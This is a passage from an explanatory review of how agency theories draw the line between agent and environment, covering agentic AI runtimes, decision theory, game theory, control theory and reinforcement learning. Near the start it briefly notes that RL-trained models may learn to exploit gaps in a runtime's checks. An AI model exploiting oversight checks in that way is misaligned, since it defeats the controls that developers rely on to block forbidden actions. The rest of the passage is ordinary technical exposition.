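The separation also creates a bottleneck, because the model and the runtime can exchange only text and structured commands. If the model is unsure whether a repair is safe, its uncertainty affects the runtime only if the model expresses it in a form the runtime can use. In a brain, by contrast, the circuits that select actions have continuous access to signals about confidence and bodily state. The agent's behaviour can also change when developers merely reformat a prompt or store its notes differently. This makes testing harder, because a model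 may seem incapable of a task until a small change to the runtime lets it succeed.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* compares this design with two alternatives. Bounded services let people decide what action to take, though people may still rely too heavily on the system's advice. Integrated agents learn more of the control themselves, which may make them more robust but leaves fewer points where outsiders can inspect or restrain them. The paper is a conceptual analysis with no experiments of its own, and it leaves open which design will work best.

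It does expect the division to weaken. As developers train models with reinforcement learning on long sequences of tool use, the models learn for themselves which tools to use, when to stop and how to recover from errors. The runtime can still block a forbidden command, but a model trained this way may also learn to exploit gaps in the runtime's checks.

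## Do decision theory, game theory and control theory separate chooser and world too?

Like AIXI, decision theory, game theory and control theory usually place the chooser outside the thing it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant find this dualistic assumption throughout the leading theories of rational agency. Decision theory is about how a person should choose under uncertainty, game theory is about people whose choices affect one another, and control theory is about how to steer machines. In each field, some researchers have tried to include part of the chooser in the thing it acts on.

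### Savage's omelette

The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book first published in 1954, builds decision theory from three parts:

- A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. The "world" is whatever the person is uncertain about, which may be as small as one egg.
- A consequence is anything that may happen to the person.
- An act is a function that gives a consequence for every state.

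In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

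Each row is an act, and two acts with the same consequences in every state count as one. If the cook also doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, each state must include that too, and the table needs four columns instead of two.

A rational person in this theory chooses the act *f* with the highest expected utility:

EU(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s))

The sum runs over the states s, and u measures how much the person values each consequence. Suppose a six-egg omelette is worth 10, a five-egg omelette 8 and no omelette 0, while washing a saucer or wasting one good egg subtracts 1. If the egg has a 20% chance of being rotten, breaking it into the bowl is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, breaking it into the saucer 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6, and throwing it away 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.2. The cook should use the saucer. Below a 12.5% chance of a rotten egg, the bowl is better.

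The formula uses the same probabilities P(s) in every row. This is reasonable for an egg, which was good or rotten before the cook decided.

### Small worlds

An act can be a whole plan, such as "break the egg into the bowl, and if that ruins the omelette, have toast". Savage calls this the "look before you leap" principle. At its extreme, a person would choose one policy for the rest of their life, covering every contingency, which is roughly what AIXI's formula does. Savage thought this "utterly ridiculous" as a demand on people, who can't plan a picnic or play chess that way. They have to isolate a small world and apply the theory there. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) criticizes modern followers of the theory for treating it as the rational way to choose in all circumstances.

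Reducing a decision to a small world can distort the answer. In one of Savage's examples, a man called Jones is choosing between a sedan and a convertible. In the small world, owning the convertible is a definite consequence, but its value depends on things the small world leaves out, such as whether Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm.

Suppose the convertible is worth 3 units more than the sedan if Jones gets the holiday and 1 unit more if he doesn't, and he thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. A ticket that pays the convertible if the holiday happens and the sedan otherwise is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 more than a sedan. The opposite ticket is worth only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 more. An observer who assumed that the convertible's extra value didn't depend on the holiday would infer from this 3-to-1 ratio that Jones gives the holiday a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

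Savage shows that a small world gives the right probabilities if the difference in value between two consequences is, on average, the same whichever small-world event occurs. An ordinary lottery meets this condition because the ticket numbers are unrelated to how useful a car is. But Savage found no general way to check the condition without taking the whole "grand world" more seriously than he wanted to. Choosing a small world remained a matter of judgement and experience, as is a designer's choice of boundary in reinforcement learning.

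### When the act changes the odds

Savage also describes a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would still buy it if he knew the Democrats would. He therefore buys it without knowing who will win. This reasoning is safe because buying the property won't affect who wins.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a case where similar reasoning fails, which the blog Commonplaces and Comments (2011) recounts from his book *The Logic of Decision*. A country is deciding whether to give up its nuclear weapons, and the possible states are war and peace. Suppose its leaders value the results as follows:

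| Act | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weapons | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

Disarming is 50 better in both columns, so in the language of decision theory it dominates keeping the weapons. But the leaders still need to consider how likely war is, because the weapons may deter an attack. If the chance of war is 10% with them and 80% without them, keeping them has an expected value of 0.1 × (−100) = −10, while disarming has an expected value of 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30.

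Jeffrey pointed out that the dominance argument also assumes that the probability of each state is the same whichever act the person performs. Supporters of disarmament could try to defend this assumption by arguing that the weapons deter attacks but raise the risk of accidental war by the same amount.

Savage's framework can handle deterrence if the states describe how the rival would respond to each act:

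| State | Probability | Keep the weapons | Disarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks in any case | 0.1 | −100 | −50 |
| The rival attacks only a disarmed country | 0.7 | 0 | −50 |
| The rival never attacks | 0.2 | 0 | 50 |

The expected values are still −10 and −30, but disarming no longer dominates, because it is worse in the middle row. The act now has no effect on which state is real. Each state works like one of the environments in AIXI's hypothesis class, in that it specifies a response to every action.

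### Jeffrey puts the act into the world

Jeffrey's own solution was to change the theory. Jeffrey, in *Decision*, describes a framework that he and Ethan Bolker offered in 1965, in which an act is a proposition that the person makes true. "The country disarms" is then the same kind of thing as "it rains tomorrow", and a single probability distribution covers the person's choices along with the rest of nature. The value of an act A, which Jeffrey calls its desirability, is the expected utility given that A is true:

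des A = E(u | A)

With this formula, the leaders can keep the original two states and use the probability of war given each act. They can also rank things they cannot control, such as sunshine and rain.

But the formula counts an act as evidence even about things that the act doesn't cause. Jeffrey illustrates this with a hypothesis of the statistician R. A. Fisher, who suggested in the 1950s that one gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Smoking does cause lung cancer, but suppose a smoker believes that the gene is the whole explanation. In Jeffrey's figures:

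- The smoker has a 30% chance of carrying the gene.
- Carriers continue smoking with probability 0.9, and other people with probability 0.5.
- Carriers get cancer with probability 0.2, and other people with probability 0.01, whether or not they smoke.

Continuing to smoke is evidence of the gene, so the probability of cancer is 0.093 if the smoker continues and 0.025 if the smoker quits. The smoker values avoiding cancer at about 95 points and the pleasure of smoking at 5 or less, which makes quitting 1.8 points more desirable. Yet if the smoker knew whether they had the gene, continuing would be better by 4.2 points for a carrier and 4.96 for a non-carrier, because on Fisher's hypothesis quitting does not improve the smoker's health.

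Philosophers call cases like this Newcomb problems. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, notes that Jeffrey concluded from them that the best act is not always the one with the highest desirability. Savage's theory handles them correctly as long as the acts cannot influence the states. Several philosophers responded to these problems by developing causal decision theory, which keeps Jeffrey's propositions but adds assumptions about what causes what. In the version Jeffrey liked best, an act's value is its average desirability over the rival causal hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities.

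Jeffrey later questioned whether Newcomb problems are decisions at all. The usual descriptions give both the probability of cancer for each act and the probability of each act for people with and without cancer. Together these figures determine how likely the person is to perform each act, and in the smoking example they put the probability of continuing at 0.62 before the smoker has thought about it. According to Jeffrey, people who are really making a decision treat the probabilities of their options as inputs to their other probabilities. So although Jeffrey put acts into the same space as everything else, a deliberating person still has to treat them differently from events like the weather.

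### What a game leaves out

Game theorists define a game in strategic form by listing the players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of strategies. A player who reasons carefully and one who tosses a coin get the same payoff if they end up with the same strategy.

Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, use the example of two large firms that can either cooperate or sue each other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a large penalty p. If r is 1 and p is 10, one firm's payoffs are:

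| This firm | The other cooperates | The other sues |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 0 | −10 |
| Sues | 1 | −9 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Suing gives a firm 1 more in each column, so both firms sue and get −9, although each would have got 0 if both had cooperated. The reasoning has the same form as the argument for disarmament, with the other firm's choice as the state, so it also needs the premise that the other firm's choice doesn't depend on this one's.

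Standard game theory makes this assumption. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the field, wrote that the rules make each player choose without knowing the other's choice. They also considered the possibility that one player "finds out" the other's choice. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching while the other players' strategies stay fixed. Halpern and Pass call such players opaque.

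### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) makes players' decision procedures visible to each other by having each player submit a program to play on their behalf. A computer runs the programs, and each program can read the others' text. This is possible because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

In the game between the two firms, each could submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and sues otherwise. If both do so, the texts match and each firm gets 0. If one firm submits anything else, the other's program sues, so the firm that changed its program gets at most −9. Neither can gain by changing its program, and both cooperate even though they play only once.

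Tennenholtz proves more generally that a program equilibrium can produce any combination of payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their strategies, perhaps at random, as long as each player gets at least their threat point. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player, which is −9 in this game. The programs play the agreed strategies if all their texts match. If one player submits a different program, the other programs hold that player to the threat point.

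This includes bad outcomes as well as good ones. For example, both firms could submit programs that sue with probability 0.9 if the texts match. Each firm then gets 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.1, but neither can do better by submitting a different program, since the other program would then be certain to sue.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle. If two firms both want to cooperate but one programmer adds an extra blank line, the programs' texts no longer match and the firms sue each other. Cooper and colleagues instead study programs that simulate their opponents and respond to the simulated behaviour, so differences in wording don't matter. These programs need a way to stop, because two programs that always began by simulating each other would never finish.

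Program equilibrium puts the programs inside the game but leaves the people choosing them outside, so it moves the boundary without removing it. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which the strategies are programs, and nobody in that game can see how a programmer chose one. The computation a program uses also doesn't reduce anyone's payoff, however much the program has to read.

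### Players who give themselves away

Halpern and Pass don't require anyone to publish a program. Their players are translucent, meaning that a change of plan may show. Each firm in their example has to discuss its decision with its board, and news of the discussion may leak. Suppose a firm believes that if it decides to sue, the other firm will find out with probability ε (the Greek letter epsilon) and sue in return. If the other firm would otherwise cooperate, suing is worth

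r − εp

Cooperating is worth 0, so the firm should cooperate whenever the expected penalty, εp, is greater than the reward, r. If the reward is 1 and the penalty is 10, it should cooperate when a leak is more than 10% likely. The same can happen between individuals, whose faces may reveal that they intend to cheat.

The general theory describes each player's beliefs about what would happen if they switched strategies. For every state of the game, a "closest-state function" gives the state that would result from the switch, after the other players have finished reacting. A player is rational if no switch would raise their expected payoff in the resulting states. Standard game theory is the special case in which the other players' strategies and beliefs stay the same after the switch.

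Halpern and Pass considered adding the leaks to the game as extra moves, but a player might react to a leak, that reaction might leak too, and so on. Describing only the final result avoids this problem.

When the closest-state function is unrestricted, the theory rules out very few strategies. Halpern and Pass repeatedly remove any strategy whose best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative, until no more can be removed. In the example, payoffs range from −9 to 1 for suing and from −10 to 0 for cooperating. Neither strategy's best payoff is lower than the other's worst, so both survive, whereas standard theory allows only suing. The prediction therefore depends on what the players believe about leaks, and a firm might cooperate because it fears a leak that could never happen.

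### Controllers and plants

A control engineer calls the machine or process to be steered the plant. In a car with cruise control, the plant is the car. A sensor measures its speed, the controller calculates a command, and an actuator moves the throttle. A simple controller might use the rule

command = K × (target speed − measured speed)

where K determines how strongly it reacts. If K is 2 and the car is going 4 km/h too slowly, the command is to open the throttle by 8 units. Engineers draw the parts as boxes and the signals between them as arrows. As the article *Jan C. Willems’ behavioral systems theory* (2025) describes this approach, the outputs of one system are imposed as inputs on another.

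The arrows run in one direction, but physically connected parts usually affect each other. Suppose a battery supplies 12 volts when nothing is attached to it and has an internal resistance of 1 ohm. If V is the voltage between its terminals and I is the current, the battery satisfies V = 12 − I. A lamp with a resistance of 5 ohms satisfies V = 5I. When the two are connected, both equations must hold, so the current is 2 amps and the voltage is 10. With a 2-ohm lamp instead, the current rises to 4 amps and the voltage falls to 8. A diagram in which the battery sends a fixed 12 volts to the lamp would give the wrong voltage and current in both cases.

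From the 1980s onwards, the mathematician and engineer Jan C. Willems developed an alternative called the behavioural approach. It treats a system as the set of everything its laws allow to happen, instead of as an input/output device (Adam and Dahleh, 2019). For the battery, the set is all pairs of V and I with V = 12 − I, and for the lamp, all pairs with V = 5I. When the two are connected, they share both variables, so the only possible pair is the one in both sets, 10 volts and 2 amps. For systems that change over time, the sets contain whole histories of the variables.

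The equation V = 5I relates voltage and current without making either the cause of the other. An engineer can set the voltage and observe the current, or set the current and observe the voltage. In *Behavioral Systems Theory*, Zerz (2008) explains that the behavioral approach treats all variables alike at first, then uses the system's laws to determine which can be inputs and which outputs. These laws generally allow more than one choice.

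Willems (2008), in *Modeling Interconnected Systems*, also treats control as a way of connecting systems. A spring-loaded door closer is an example. If θ is the door's angle, J its moment of inertia and F the torque on it, the door satisfies J × (acceleration of θ) = F. The closer satisfies F = −kθ − d × (speed of θ), where k is the stiffness of the spring and d the strength of the damping. Bolting the two together makes them share θ and F, and the door swings shut. The closer controls the door without a separate sensor or actuator and without sending a command.

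One-way arrows are still a good approximation for many machines, often because engineers designed them that way. If the battery's internal resistance were 0.01 ohms instead of 1, changing the lamp would lower the voltage only from 11.98 to 11.94 volts. Engineers likewise build a robot's computer so that a jammed wheel doesn't interfere with the program that sent the command. In *System Interconnection*, Willems (2009) still draws a boundary between the system and its environment, but lets influence cross it in both directions.

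### Comparing the three theories

| Theory | What the standard version leaves outside | What its critics changed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | The choice, which has no probability and no effect on the state | Jeffrey made acts propositions with probabilities of their own |
| Game theory | The players' reasoning, which nobody else can observe | Tennenholtz let programs read each other, and Halpern and Pass let a change of plan affect the other players |
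| Control theory | The controller's calculations, which the plant affects only through sensors | Willems replaced one-way signals with shared variables |

Savage's ideal person can't be uncertain about any mathematical question that logic can settle, and could give the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand. The revised versions of decision theory and game theory, which use Jeffrey's propositions and Tennenholtz's programs, still don't account for the time and resources that reasoning takes. Willems's approach can include the controller as an ordinary physical object, with its heat and power use as variables like any others. But his equations describe only what the joined systems can do. They don't compare the controller's action with the alternatives, and decision theory and game theory need to separate chooser and world to make that comparison.

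## Does it matter where the line is drawn?

Decision theory and game theory need a line between chooser and world, but in reinforcement learning the designer decides where it goes. The decision may make no physical difference. Suppose a short routine shrinks the large images from the warehouse robot's camera before the rest of the program uses them. The designer can count this routine as the last stage of the environment or the first stage of the agent, and the robot moves the same way in both cases.

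### One program, two guarantees

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that moving the boundary can change the mathematical guarantees even when the program stays the same. Jiang starts with Atari programs, which usually shrink the screen image before passing it to a neural network. Many are designed to learn the optimal action value Q\*(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. If the shrinking belongs to the agent, the states are full-size screens. If it belongs to the environment, the states are small images, and two screens that shrink to the same image share one value. So there are at least two versions of Q\*, and it is unclear which one the program is learning.

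Jiang's smallest example is a one-step task with only one action. It starts in situation A or B with equal probability. The reward is 1 in A and 0 in B, and the only model available to the program predicts a reward of 0.5 in both.

A standard result guarantees that the program's policy is worth at least

v\* − 2√(C(ε + g))

Here v\* is the value of the best policy, and ε is the error left over from imperfect fitting, which is 0 in this example. C depends on how thoroughly the data covers the actions, and with a single action it is 1. The last term, g, is the average squared gap between the best available model and the true expected reward. It depends on whether the line leaves the agent able to tell A from B:

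| | Agent can tell A from B | Agent cannot tell A from B |
|---|---|---|
| True expected reward | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 |
| Gap g | ½(0.5 − 1)² + ½(0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 | 0 |
| Guaranteed value | 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Actual value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The program fits the same model to the same rewards in both columns. The guarantee of −0.5 is true but useless, since no reward is below 0. There is only one action, so the program can't choose a bad one. Jiang uses the example only to show that the standard analysis is inconsistent.

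### A guarantee that ignores the line

Jiang's alternative analysis uses only what the candidate models predict on data that the agent could really collect, averaged over that data. These averages are the same wherever the designer draws the line. In a one-step task, the analysis requires one of the candidate models to meet two conditions:

- Its average prediction equals the average reward, for every mix of situations and actions that the candidate models' policies could produce.
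- Any other candidate's extra squared error on the data equals its average squared distance from this model, so that fitting the data reliably finds it.

The value of the program's policy is then at least the value of this model's policy minus 2√(Cε). In the example, the constant prediction of 0.5 meets both conditions, so the guarantee is 0.5 with either line. Jiang extends the method to fitted Q-iteration, a forerunner of DQN that repeatedly fits a model to the immediate reward plus the discounted best prediction for the next state.

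The drawback is that the predictions only have to be right on average. A prediction of 0.5 is wrong in both A and B, so the analysis no longer gives the value of a particular state. It also can't use the Bellman equation in its usual form, which holds state by state.

It also doesn't compare the program with the best possible policy, because which policies are possible depends on the line too. Suppose going left in A or right in B gives a reward of 1, and the other turn gives nothing. An agent that can tell A from B can get 1 every time, but if the shrinking has erased the difference, no policy averages more than 0.5. The value of one fixed program doesn't depend on the line, since anyone can run it many times and average the returns. For example, a program that always goes left averages 0.5, whatever the designer calls its state.

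Averages have the advantage that researchers can test them against data. To check a model's prediction for one exact screen, a researcher would have to return to that screen many times, which is rarely possible outside a simulator. Testing the new conditions for every candidate model still takes a lot of computation. Jiang does not want researchers to abandon the older analyses, whose stronger assumptions make the mathematics easier.

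Where the line is drawn matters in practice when one program learns from another. In a simulated game, a planner can save the computer's memory, try a move and restore the memory. If the saved memory includes the random number generator, the planner can find out how every coin will land. In a game that rewards a correct call with 1 point and a pass with 0.8, this planner always calls correctly and never passes. A learner that sees only the screen and copies the planner's mix of calls scores 0.5 on average, when passing would have scored 0.8. Jiang proves that demonstrations by an optimal player can be completely useless to a learner that receives less information.

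### Is agency in the eye of the beholder?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to what counts as an agent. In the definition they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these properties depends on an arbitrary choice, and that the four choices together make up a reference frame.

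They illustrate the boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. The stick may be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, similarly suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control over its environment. But the activity also gives a reason for choosing one boundary over another. The boundary is at the tip of the stick when the person is feeling their way along a dark corridor, but at the hand when they are checking the stick for cracks.

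The source of an action can be just as unclear. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that falls over may have been hit by a wrecking ball. Abel and colleagues rely here on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which counts a system as an agent if a change in the effects of its actions would lead it to change its policy. In one example, a mouse on an icy floor chooses to go left or right, and has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 for choosing left. If the cheese were usually on the left and the mouse knew it, the mouse would choose left instead. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not behave differently if the pipe were wider.

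Whether a system counts as an agent depends on which variables the experimenter includes. A thermostat by itself is not an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most policies trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished policy usually does not.

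Even so, some descriptions are wrong. In an actor-critic system, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor chooses actions based on those predictions. One plausible-looking diagram treats only the critic as an agent, which falsely implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. The method of Kenton and colleagues identifies two agents, though they also accept a coarser diagram that shows the whole system as one agent. A modeller can therefore count one agent or two, but can't treat the actor as a passive part.

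The method is limited because it assumes that agents respond optimally to every change they learn about, and because it treats a human and a robot as a single agent if they share exactly the same goal.

Goals are the hardest property to determine, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. In reinforcement learning, if the reward is always zero, every policy is optimal, so that reward is consistent with any behaviour. To exclude such goals, researchers need a further principle, like preferring simple goals or asking whether a goal helps to explain the system. These principles distinguish the rock from a working thermostat. Giving the rock a goal adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity, while a working thermostat's goal lets us predict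 what it will do when someone opens a window.

Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. A fixed policy adapts in the sense that it gives different actions for different inputs, but not in the sense of changing the action it gives for the same input.

Abel and colleagues make a good case that somebody has to choose a frame, but "arbitrary" is too strong, because some frames may still be better than others. In physics, speed also depends on a frame of reference, but exact rules convert a speed from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues don't yet have such rules, a formal definition of a frame, or a proof of their claim. They also leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

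### A boundary in the Game of Life

So far, someone has always divided the system into parts before asking about agents, but a physical world comes with no such division. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Alex Lewandowski and colleagues work out when a region of such a world behaves like an agent with its own inputs and outputs.

Their worlds are universal, meaning that they can carry out any computation. They are also local, so what happens at each place depends only on that place and its immediate surroundings, and the rule is the same everywhere. One example is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on an endless grid of cells that are each live or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Suitable patterns of cells can work as a computer.

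Influence travels at most one cell per step, so a cell's state one step ahead depends on itself and its 8 neighbours, and its state two steps ahead depends on itself and the surrounding 24 cells. The state of a 10 by 10 block also depends on a ring of cells outside it, which contains 44 cells for one step ahead and 300 for five.

An embedded agent in this world is an automaton, a simple machine made of cells. Its interior cells store its memory, its input cells hold the latest observation, and its output cells hold its action. One turn of the automaton may take several steps of the world, say k of them. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the automaton is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a partially observable Markov decision process if this condition holds:

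the outside cells that can affect the interior within k steps = the input cells

Because the world is local, the interior and the ring around it determine the interior's state k steps later. If the ring is the input, the new memory is therefore a function of the old memory and the observation, just as in a policy with memory. The hidden state of the decision process is the whole grid, including the cells that make up the automaton.

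This condition is easy to meet if anything can count as an input. Every finite block of cells has a ring around it, even a block of dead cells in an empty part of the grid. So we can use the result to test a proposed boundary, but not to determine which blocks are agents. The condition is much harder to meet if the designer chooses the inputs first. The warehouse robot's camera image and battery reading would satisfy it only if nothing else, including heat and stray radio signals, could affect the program's memory.

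*Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects a clean boundary with the Markov assumption. Without that assumption, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup argue, actions also help to construct the agent's state, as when someone organises a desk before starting work, and the boundary blurs. They don't think partial observability captures this, because it still assumes a complete world state independent of the agent's point of view. The Game of Life has such a state by definition, so an automaton can have a very incomplete view of the grid and still have an exact boundary. They object to assuming such a state when describing real agents, and have so far only sketched an alternative.

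### What the automaton cannot do

An automaton inside the world has limits that AIXI doesn't. If its interior has 10 cells, it can be in only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. With a constant input, it must start repeating itself within 1,024 turns, so it can't produce a sequence that takes longer to repeat. A larger interior raises this limit, but the interior is always finite, so the infinite grid outside has room for a machine that can exceed it. The automaton also has a minimum size and may need several steps of the world for each turn, so in general it can't observe the world in full detail or keep up with every change.

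Lewandowski and colleagues propose a goal for such an agent, which they call interactivity:

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour, as in AIXI's weights, and in the second term that program can use the past behaviour as input. Interactivity is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past behaviour. They prove that an automaton's capacity limits how interactive it can be, and that this maximum grows with capacity. They also prove that an agent with a practical version of this goal does worse if it stops learning.

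The experiments tested this practical version in ordinary neural networks that observed only their own actions. Deep linear networks sustained their interactivity and improved with more layers, while a standard nonlinear network collapsed. These results are evidence about which networks can keep learning, but they don't test the boundary, because the networks had no environment outside themselves.

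### When other agents are learning

From one robot's point of view, the other robots in the warehouse are part of the environment. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that each agent therefore divides the same world into agent and environment in its own way. If the other robots are also learning, each robot's environment keeps changing.

Suppose two robots meet at a junction. The first earns 1 if it drives through while the other waits, −1 if they collide, and 0 if it waits itself. If the other robot waits with probability 0.9, the expected reward for driving is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Now suppose the other robot learns to wait with probability only 0.3, while the floor, the rewards and the first robot's program stay the same. The expected reward for driving falls to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the first robot should wait instead.

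Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, shows that averaging over the other robot's choices in this way gives the first robot an ordinary Markov decision process with the same probabilities and expected rewards as the full game. This holds as long as the other robot's policy depends only on the current state and stays fixed during each episode (one complete attempt at the task). After an episode, the other robot may update its policy, which changes the process the first robot faces. The expected reward for an action can change by at most 2 × (largest possible reward or penalty) × (change in the other robot's policy). At the junction this limit is 2 × 1 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is exactly the drop from 0.8 to −0.4.

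These changes can make what a robot has learned out of date. Malenfant looks at patterns that appear in most successful attempts, such as passing through a certain corridor, and calculates how long they are guaranteed to stay common. The guaranteed number of episodes is

m × p / (d × n), rounded down

Here m is the pattern's initial frequency among successes minus the required minimum, and p is the initial chance of success. The other robot's policy can change by at most d per episode, and each episode has at most n moves. If a pattern initially appears in 95% of successes and the minimum is 75%, m is 0.2. With p = 0.8, d = 0.001 and n = 10, the pattern is safe for 16 episodes. Halving the other robot's learning rate roughly halves d, which extends the guarantee to about 32 episodes.

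A pattern may last much longer than this, and it can last forever if the other robot stops learning. In a small corridor game that Malenfant could solve exactly, the pattern's lifetime was almost perfectly inversely proportional to the learning rate. The evidence from robots or programs that learn together is weaker. In eight pairings of learning agents, a decline in the pattern's frequency predicted later failures better than a decline in reward did, with average precision of 0.971 against 0.743. But Malenfant switched to this measure after the originally planned one scored only 0.526. Two larger studies, each with 64 runs, followed plans fixed in advance and also found that the pattern's decline predicted failure, but neither the control task nor the image-recognition task they used included other learning agents.

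The first robot's actions and percepts stay the same and only the environment's responses change, although Malenfant describes this as the boundary moving. If the designer drew the line around both robots and treated them as a single agent, the environment would stop changing, and the other robot's learning would become part of the agent's own learning.

A modeller could also drop the line and describe the robots and the warehouse as one process, which may be much simpler. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) gives an example in which a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states, while models of the agent and of the whole process need only finitely many. A door that opens only when a robot has made equal numbers of left and right turns would be a similar case. A full model of the door must keep a count that can grow without limit.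 If the robot always alternates left and right, a model of the robot and door together needs only two states, but it can't predict what would happen if the robot turned left twice.

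## Is the body part of the agent or part of the environment?

Sutton and Barto's rule puts an animal's muscles and sense organs in the environment, together with whatever computes the reward. A rat gets cheese from the outside world, but its own brain turns the taste into a signal that makes the rat more likely to come back. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning obscures this because it has one box for the agent and one for the environment, with the reward coming out of the environment as if a trainer had supplied it.

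### The organism and its two environments

Barto, Singh and Chentanez (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, redrew the diagram to fit animals. They split the environment into an external and an internal part, and called the agent and the internal part together the "organism". One turn then works like this:

1. The agent sends a decision to the internal environment, such as to reach for the cheese.
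2. The internal environment, which includes the muscles, turns the decision into an action on the external environment.
3. The external environment sends back sensations.
4. The internal environment gives the agent a state based on these sensations and on the condition of the body.
5. The critic, a part of the internal environment, computes the reward from the same information and sends it to the agent.

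In both diagrams the critic is beyond the agent's direct control. A hungry rat can decide to eat, for example, but it can't decide to find hunger pleasant. The usual diagram suggests that the critic is also outside the animal. The redrawn one puts it in the animal's head and groups it with other things the agent can't directly control, such as blood sugar.

Barto and colleagues conclude that all reward is intrinsic. Even a pat on the head has to pass through the senses and the critic before it counts as a reward. This also suggests building machines that, like animals, use the same critic for everything they learn. Programmers usually write a new reward function for each task, such as 1 for winning at backgammon and 0 for losing.

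### A playroom with a toy monkey

Barto and colleagues tested one such critic in a simulated playroom. The room contained a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey and two blocks that turned music on and off. The agent moved an eye, a hand and a marker, and it could use an object only when its eye and hand were both on it. The monkey cried out if the bell rang in the dark while music was playing. Making it cry out took 14 steps, because the agent had to turn the light on to find the block that started the music and then turn the light off again.

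When the agent first happened to turn on the light, it began to learn a reusable routine for doing so and a model that predicted the result. The critic then rewarded each change in light or sound in proportion to the model's error, so the agent repeated the event until it could predict it well. By then the reward had faded, and the agent moved on. It learned to work the light first and later used this skill to start the music and frighten the monkey.

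In a further test, two agents received an extra reward whenever the monkey cried out, but only one was also rewarded for surprise. The agent rewarded for surprise learned the task much more easily on average over 100 runs. Its designers had given it some help by programming it to track light and sound, which the task required.

Rewarding an agent for surprise makes it harder to say where the agent ends, because two agents that take the same actions can earn different rewards if their models make different predictions. A Cartesian environment responds only to actions, so to keep the boundary, the designer has to count the predictive model as part of the internal environment.

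### Searching for the best reward

Surprise was the designers' guess at a useful reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, searched for the best one instead. They start with a fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole life, much as reproductive success does for an animal. The agent learns from a reward r, which may be different. The best reward function is

r\* = arg max(r) E[F(h)]

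where h is the history that the agent produces while learning from r, and E is the average over many lives in different environments. There are two searches here. During each life, the agent looks for behaviour that earns reward. Across lives, the designer (or evolution) looks for the reward function whose learners have the highest fitness.

In their hungry-thirsty experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6 by 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 per step. Singh, Lewis and Barto tested 3,240 reward functions, and this one was the best:

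| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The best reward function gives a hungry agent 0.04 less reward when it is also thirsty, whereas one that copied the fitness function would ignore thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included some such penalty. But if avoiding thirst was too rewarding, the agents drank so much that they didn't eat often enough.

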